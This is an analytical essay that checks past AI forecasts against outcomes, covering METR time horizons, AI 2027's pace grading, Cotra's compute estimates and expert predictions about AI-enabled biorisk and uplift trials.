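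Revenue was the biggest error. Few people were more excited about AI than these respondents, but they expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of the error came from the starting figure the organisers gave them, which was $4.7 billion because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true combined rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The old figure therefore accounts for around 40% of the error. The rest is because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

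But they overestimated how much public concern would grow, expecting it to reach about five times its starting level. It rose by roughly half. Self-selection may explain the error, since people who read a newsletter about AI and worry about extinction can easily overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. The respondents had a mixed record predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are.

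### Early and late dates for HLMI

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the early group's average accuracy score was −0.014 and the late group's was 0.059 (higher is better). This difference is tiny compared with the range of individual accuracy scores, about −6 to 2, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

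People often treat accurate near-term forecasts as evidence for the forecaster's long-term views. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* makes this argument cautiously. Its respondents had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which it says would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But the people who expected HLMI later were also about right on benchmarks, so those results give no reason to prefer the earlier date.

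Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thinks AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmark progress reflects progress towards human-level AI. RE-Bench tasks, for instance, give quick feedback, and an AI system can do them one at a time, whereas real AI research involves many parallel projects and millions of lines of code.

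However, the survey provides little evidence about people who predict very late dates for HLMI. Ninety per cent of respondents expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "late" group expected it in the 2030s. A fair test would need many people who expect HLMI in 2060 or later, and such people rarely sign up for surveys like this one.

Some forecasters with short timelines did very well. The writer Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413, and three AI Futures Project staff members finished 10th, 16th and 41st. But staff could choose whether to show their names, so we don't know how any others did. The three staff members did especially well on Cybench and on public concern, but each did worst on a benchmark where he overestimated progress.

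The organisers repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions again include benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Most of the answers depend on end-of-year figures, so the survey cannot be fully scored until 2027.

### Carlini's test of overconfidence

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for finding ways to attack AI systems, complains that people are very sure where AI is going, although five years earlier they would have been just as sure and completely wrong. To help readers find this out for themselves, Carlini (2024) posted about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI*. Readers give a probability for the half that are yes-or-no questions and a 90% range for the rest. Anyone who leaves an email address gets a reminder of their predictions every January from 2026 to 2030.

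The ranges can reveal overconfidence long before 2030. Suppose ten people give 90% ranges for the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2027. Four say 40–60%, three say 65–80% and three say 85–95%. These three ranges don't overlap, so at least six people will be wrong whatever the score is. If the ten were well calibrated, we would expect only about one to be wrong.

A single question like this doesn't prove poor calibration, because even well-calibrated people are sometimes wrong, and they may all be wrong together. But the same check can be repeated over many questions. For each question, the highest share of ranges that can be right is the share containing whichever value lies inside the most ranges. If this maximum averages 60% over fifteen fairly independent questions, at least 40% of all the ranges will miss, which bad luck can't plausibly explain.

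If two people's ranges for a question don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong. If both people are well calibrated, each should be wrong on only 10% of questions, so over a long series their ranges should fail to overlap on at most 10% + 10% = 20% of them. If the ranges fail to overlap on half the questions, the two people can't both be well calibrated.

The test doesn't show which of the two is overconfident. It also misses shared overconfidence, because a group that agrees on a narrow range will pass however wrong that range is. People who interpret a question differently may give incompatible ranges without being overconfident.

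Self-selection is less of a problem here than in the AI Digest survey. If people give ranges that can't all be right, they were overconfident regardless of how they were selected, though this wouldn't show that AI researchers or the public are overconfident too. Carlini's readers may look better calibrated than they usually are, because they can skip any question and he tells them before the first one how wrong confident people tend to be.

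## Trend extrapolations and scenarios

Most volunteers and panel members give a number without showing how they reached it. Some forecasters measure how fast something has been growing and project that trend forward. Others write year-by-year scenarios, often based on the same trends. Both methods make the assumptions visible, so when a forecast fails, readers can often see which assumption was wrong.

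### Cotra's estimates from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. By "transformative" she meant having at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, using biology for reference points. The lowest reference point was the computation a person's brain does while they grow up, and the highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She then estimated when a company could afford the training, as computing power got cheaper, training methods improved and budgets grew.

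Her lowest and highest reference points differ by about 17 orders of magnitude, so the result was bound to be uncertain. Her median was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030. In a debate in late 2023 she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for a somewhat different milestone, AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

Nobody can score Cotra's forecast dates yet, but some of her assumptions can be checked. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by about 2025, which was close. She also assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 5, while halving every eight months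 cuts it by a factor of about 500. An error that large makes the forecast dates too late, and Cotra's revisions have all moved them earlier.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon trend is the most quoted in AI, and it doesn't rely on assumptions about the brain. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then has an AI system try each task six times and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as human completion time increases. The system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

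A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours, and on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

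*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

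Growth over m months is by a factor of 2^(m/d), where d is the doubling time in months. The table starts from 50 minutes and shows how much the result after 18 months depends on d.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in 18 months | Horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 6 times | 5 hours |
| 4.3 months | 7 times | 18 times | 15 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 32 times | 27 hours |

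By November 2026, 20 months after the paper came out, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than four times the six hours implied by the paper's headline seven-month trend. The paper did mention that growth might have sped up since 2024. Early in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large part of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Growth has not slowed yet.

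The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

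Equal multiples of the horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard the tasks were for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up around 2024, when the best models were crossing that range. It can't explain the growth since then, because the best models have been well past 30 minutes.

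### Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts of the trend

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought that progress in 2025 might be much faster than the trend because companies were doing far more reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he says this could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, the best model that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The doubling time had been around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but much less than he had thought possible. Claude Opus 4.6 reached eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in his scenario.

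Greenblatt had called very fast progress plausible but hadn't given it as his median forecast, so this was a modest error. He responded by lowering his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. That would require AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which he thought unlikely.

His scepticism was reasonable, but it looks weaker now. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Reaching a working month of about 167 hours by January 2028 would take nearly nine doublings, or one every 3.3 months. When METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model nine months after GPT-5, its 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, which implies a doubling time of about three months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Mythos may have been unusually good, but progress since he wrote has roughly matched the pace he thought unlikely.

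Cotra made the opposite adjustment. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20, but she went higher in case the recent faster growth was real. She put a 60% chance on a result between 15 and 40 hours.

Five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She knew the new estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, but was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

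On METR's November figures, her first forecast looks more accurate than her correction, since 27 hours is close to her median of 24 and far from 100. The comparison is imperfect because METR has switched to new, harder tasks, after warning that its old ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours. She had also predicted that METR would struggle to measure the true figure. Still, she may have overcorrected in response to one surprising model, which is easy for a forecaster to do.

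Cotra also doubts that horizons of months or years mean much. Splitting an hour-long debugging job among several people would hardly help, but a team can divide up a month-long project. She compares very long projects to a hundred-question arithmetic test, which is a hundred half-minute tasks. If most long projects are like that, an AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to do a year's. This makes it hard to say what horizon an AI would need before it could replace programmers, and AI 2027's forecasts rely on that number.

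### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it as a history of the next five years and gave no probabilities. The table lists some of its main claims.

| Year | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies train models to be chatbots, which are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out that November |
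| 2023 | Huge hype, and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Much the same, though GPT-4 probably cost somewhat less |
| 2024 | Hype fades, and no model is much bigger; the US restricts chip exports to China | Hype and investment grew; models were not much bigger; the US had restricted exports in 2022 |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts; letting models work longer matters more than making them bigger | Meta's Cicero played at about that level in 2022; "reasoning" models, which work longer on each answer, took over in 2025 |
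| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious work, without speeding up world economic growth | Programmers use agents heavily; no large effect on growth so far |

Kokotajlo got the order of events and their direction mostly right. His clearest technical success was predicting that companies would improve models by letting them work longer on each answer. His dates were less accurate. The export controls and the Diplomacy result came two or three years before he expected. He wrongly expected hype to fade, and he expected AI-generated propaganda to have far more influence than it did. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, quotes an AI 2027 author as admitting that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

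Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's earlier scenario "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". That seems fair, although Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, is a colleague of Kokotajlo's and helped write AI 2027. Few people would remember the earlier scenario if it had failed, but it got too many details right for its success to be mostly luck.

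### "Situational Awareness"

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, extended two trends. He estimated that training runs used about three times as much computing power each year and that better methods made each unit of it about three times as useful, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. Growth of this kind had taken models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a jump he compared to going from a preschooler to a bright high school student. He concluded that a second such jump by 2027 would produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

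His forecasts about money have held up well. He expected yearly investment in AI to reach around $500 billion in 2026. Early that year, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft told investors they planned a combined total of more than $600 billion in capital spending, most of it related to AI. His forecast of $100 billion in AI revenue, which the AI Prophecy Index marks as confirmed, is harder to settle.

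He also wrote that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. It plainly has on exams, but it's less clear whether it has at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were the best models available. Most graduates might not meet that standard either, so the test doesn't refute his prediction.

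His most famous claim, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", still has a year to run. It will be hard to score even then because he gave no probability. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028, and that prediction is also unresolved.

### AI 2027 and the most likely year

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario AI 2027. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027 and uses its AI to speed up research. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every mental task.

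Many readers took the title as the authors' forecast of when this would happen. It was actually the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and by the time he published, his median was 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the year an event happens:

| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 20% | 55% |
| 2029 | 10% | 65% |
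| Later or never | 35% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the event has only a 35% chance of happening by the end of that year. The median is 2028, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology usually have this lopsided shape, because the technology can't arrive much sooner than expected but could arrive decades later. Kokotajlo's co-authors had later medians than he did. Alexander suggested treating the story as a fast scenario, with perhaps a one in five chance that reality would be faster.

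The whole story is much less likely to be right than its date. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Eli Lifland, another co-author, recalls in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop in their story. They had to choose some goals, and any specific choice would have been unlikely. One wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against AI 2027.

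### The pace multiplier

The authors grade the scenario by speed. They ask whether events are following roughly the path they described and, if so, how fast. A pace multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a quantity that has reached a level in the scenario, the idea amounts to

pace multiplier = time the scenario took to reach the level / time reality took

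For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, until October, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at roughly 65%. These are some of the results behind that figure:

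| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Already substantial | Far behind |

AI scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rose 2.5 points from a starting score of 72%, about a fifth of the 13 points the authors expected. AI also sped up research less than predicted, partly because, as the authors later concluded, they had overestimated how much it was helping in early 2025.

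The AI 2027 team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents appeared in mid-2025 and were impressive but unreliable. Some of the predictions were easy, and the team admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when it was written. The scenario was wrong about how close the race between companies would be. In it, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the team estimates the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

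The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was growing about as fast as predicted. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors sensibly averaged by category instead, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which lowered their score to between 58% and 66%.

A critic could call even 65% too generous. Second Thoughts points out that the authors themselves estimated the speed-up of AI research at only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centres. The speed-up matters most because the rest of the scenario, including the leap to superintelligence in 2027, depends on AI greatly accelerating research. One author replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and that revenue is good evidence of how useful AI is in practice.

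### The error in the graph

The scenario's timeline rested partly on METR's 80% horizon, whose growth its authors projected in a graph. The curve rose faster than a straight extrapolation because they expected each doubling to take less time than the one before. In August 2025, when GPT-5's 80% horizon was measured at 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. That would have required nearly a tenfold increase in under five months.

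The authors later acknowledged that the graph contained an error and did not show what their model predicted. The horizon was moving at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which programming is automated on the scenario's schedule. The second figure is a fairer test of the model, but the first is also useful because readers in April 2025 could judge the forecast only by the published curve.

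The corrected curve has since become hard to defend too. It predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of no more than 27 hours for public models even at 50% success, and 80% horizons are much shorter. If the ratio between the two is similar to GPT-5's, the best public 80% horizon is around five hours, less than a twentieth of the prediction. Companies may have better unreleased models, but one would have to be far better than the public ones to close that gap.

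### Later grades and moving dates

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the grade to roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Progress had been fast since February, but the set of predictions had also changed. The update dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses, and some about computing power, which had been one of the successes. The two grades therefore don't show exactly how much progress sped up relative to the predictions.

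The forecasters said their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI, because the survey measure they had chosen showed no growth. They suspected the measure was poor, since people seemed to be talking about AI far more than a year earlier. A reader trusted the survey more than that impression, since the forecasters mostly meet people who already care about AI.

The scenario's leap to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. If events keep following the same path at 0.65 times the speed, those figures become 32 and 51 months, which puts the leap between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, the authors doubted that this pace would hold because they expected spending on computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they put the leap between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

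Their own forecasts moved later and then earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | AI transforms research (Kokotajlo); AI outdoes the best programmers (Lifland) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | The same |
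| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | A company would sooner lose its human researchers than its AI |

The dates moved later when AI Futures Project rebuilt its model. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new version put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one had, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. In April, the dates moved earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that automating programming would take an 80% horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

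The November revision was larger than it looks in the table, because the new milestone is harder to reach. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given it only a 50% chance of being reached before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that the biggest single reason for the revision was a report by METR on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which put the measure that had been furthest behind the scenario five months ahead of it.

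Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. That was a bad miss if METR is right, and the modellers suggest several possible faults in the model without settling on one. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic made METR redact much of the evidence. A speed-up near 1.3 times would have been far less remarkable. One estimate is weak evidence of a bad miss, particularly when the corrected time-horizon curve suggests the opposite.

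### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that all these forecasts start from a misleading measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does their staff's research tasks. He estimates the horizon METR would be likely to find for a model from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements directly.

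At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). By the same comparison, AI 2027's curve is more than 110 times too high. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicts.

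METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR (2026) noted in January that companies can train their models on anything a computer can grade, so tests of that kind tend to overstate ability elsewhere. But many people use the trend as if it did apply to ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticized posts implying that AI would soon replace much of the world's office staff. Naam's figures are good evidence against those posts, and they also weaken the case for AI 2027's forecast, which depends on AI doing real research.

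Naam lists three criticisms of his own comparison, including that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. The first could explain part of the gap, but METR's direct measurement of 3.1 hours for Mythos is still about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The second could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare models from the same company.

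The criticism that some of the staff's tasks are impossible is more serious. Suppose that 15% of the tasks people give an agent can't be done, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all its tasks, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85). On GPT-5's curve, which crosses 50% at 137 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes, success reaches 94% only for tasks of less than five minutes. The impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon by a factor of more than five, although the agent is no worse at anything. They cut the 50% horizon much less, from 137 minutes to about 88. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the gap look larger than a comparison at 50% probably would.

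Impossible tasks can't easily explain the slow growth, though. If their share stays constant, the internal horizon should still double about as fast as METR's. Staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or AI may be improving more slowly at messy work than at tidy tasks. Four months of data from one company can't show which explanation is right. A better test would repeat the same real tasks with each new model.

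METR's newest tests support Naam on one point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require the kind of judgement AI research depends on. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

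## Predictions of dangerous capabilities

Warnings about AI often predict both that it will be able to help someone cause serious harm by some date and that the harm will happen. These two claims need separate scores. In 2025, for example, a panel of experts put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. If they were right, more than 98 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic even after AI gained those abilities. A year without one is therefore almost no evidence about whether a prediction of a capability was right.

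### Amodei's testimony to the Senate

Dario Amodei gave his best-known warning about biology to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes six months of work by Anthropic and biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that require specialist knowledge and can't be found in textbooks or on Google. The models of the time supplied some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the models he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, they could "fill in all the missing pieces".

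That gives a window from July 2025 to July 2026. Some news coverage simplified the claim. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports his fear that this could happen "in as little as two years". This gives only the earlier date and leaves out the condition about safeguards.

Amodei predicted a "substantial risk", not an attack. That could mean 20% or 60%, so no single outcome would refute him. His prediction is also harder to score because it assumed companies wouldn't add safeguards, and they did. But researchers can still check the claim about capability by testing models with the safeguards switched off.

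### The virology test

The 1.5% figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how the answer would change if AI gained various capabilities. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems with laboratory experiments.

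According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's full version, the median respondent thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped create the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so the forecast was at least five years too late. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their expertise. AI had probably also reached a second capability from the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

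The experts thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast for the epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This is another reason not to judge capability predictions by the harm that follows, since a capability can arrive on time and cause no harm if the precautions work.

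### Questions settled by a company's label

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards at about the start of Amodei's window. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, designed to stop sophisticated criminals or terrorists from misusing or stealing the model. Anthropic's policy requires this standard if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company can't establish that the model is well below it. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections.

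OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* said the company would treat its new agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

These decisions show only that two companies, one of them run by Amodei, could no longer confidently rule the capability out. That is weaker than showing that the capability existed, so the decisions aren't enough to score his prediction as a hit.

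The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked people to forecast decisions of this kind. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, before taking safeguards into account. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of the year. The table combines the medians and results from Epoch AI with details from *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025).

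| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes, with Deep Research | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Counted as yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes, with o3-mini | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system that the questions relied on. It dropped persuasion as a category, so the persuasion question could not be settled. It also changed how it tracked biological and chemical risks, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the weapons question would be void too. Epoch AI later counted the weapons question as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition of high risk.

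That ruling makes a large difference to the scores. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 with the weapons question included, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, and 0.14 without it, which is quite good. Forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 10% chance of yes on a copy of that question, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*. Their forecast would score 0.81 if the answer is yes.

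Using a company's label makes a question precise, and Metaculus' imaginary clairvoyant could easily answer it while the label existed. But the label records a company's decision, which can depend on regulators, publicity and the cost of safeguards as well as on what the model can do. Some respondents expected OpenAI to keep its ratings low to avoid scrutiny. In biology, it instead raised the rating without firm evidence. A respondent who gave 30% because she doubted that AI could really help novices may have been right about that and misjudged only how OpenAI would rate its models.

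The definition of high risk also covered two quite different capabilities. A model qualified if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training create any kind of threat. Many respondents argued that AI wouldn't develop new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but that they underestimated how much AI could help people with basic training.

OpenAI had predicted this change. Earlier in 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future". It applied the label within months. But as with the automated research intern, OpenAI made the prediction, defined success and judged the result.

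### Whether test scores mean practical help

An attacker has to grow cells and handle equipment as well as answer questions, so a high score on a virology test doesn't show that AI would help one. Early studies gave this objection some support. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight, statistically insignificant advantage compared with using the internet. It also describes a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to how viable attack plans were.

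The best evidence for the objection is a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus. They worked alone with minimal instructions. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial came close to the conditions in Amodei's warning.

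Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet but no AI. People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. During the study, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a wide interval that also included no effect. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, far from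 enough to turn most novices into competent virologists.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives these median predictions for the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The last column is the share with AI divided by the share without it.

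| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates and the virologists' were furthest off, perhaps because the virologists had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners. But the virologists' median predictions imply the smallest effect from AI, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. How much AI adds matters most for the danger, so the virologists may have understood that part best. The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

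These forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction from those about the virology test. The earlier panel expected AI to match the virologists at least five years later than it did, while the later panel expected AI to give beginners much more practical help than it did. The results suggest that passing the virology test meant less than the experts assumed when they said it would raise the risk of an epidemic fivefold.

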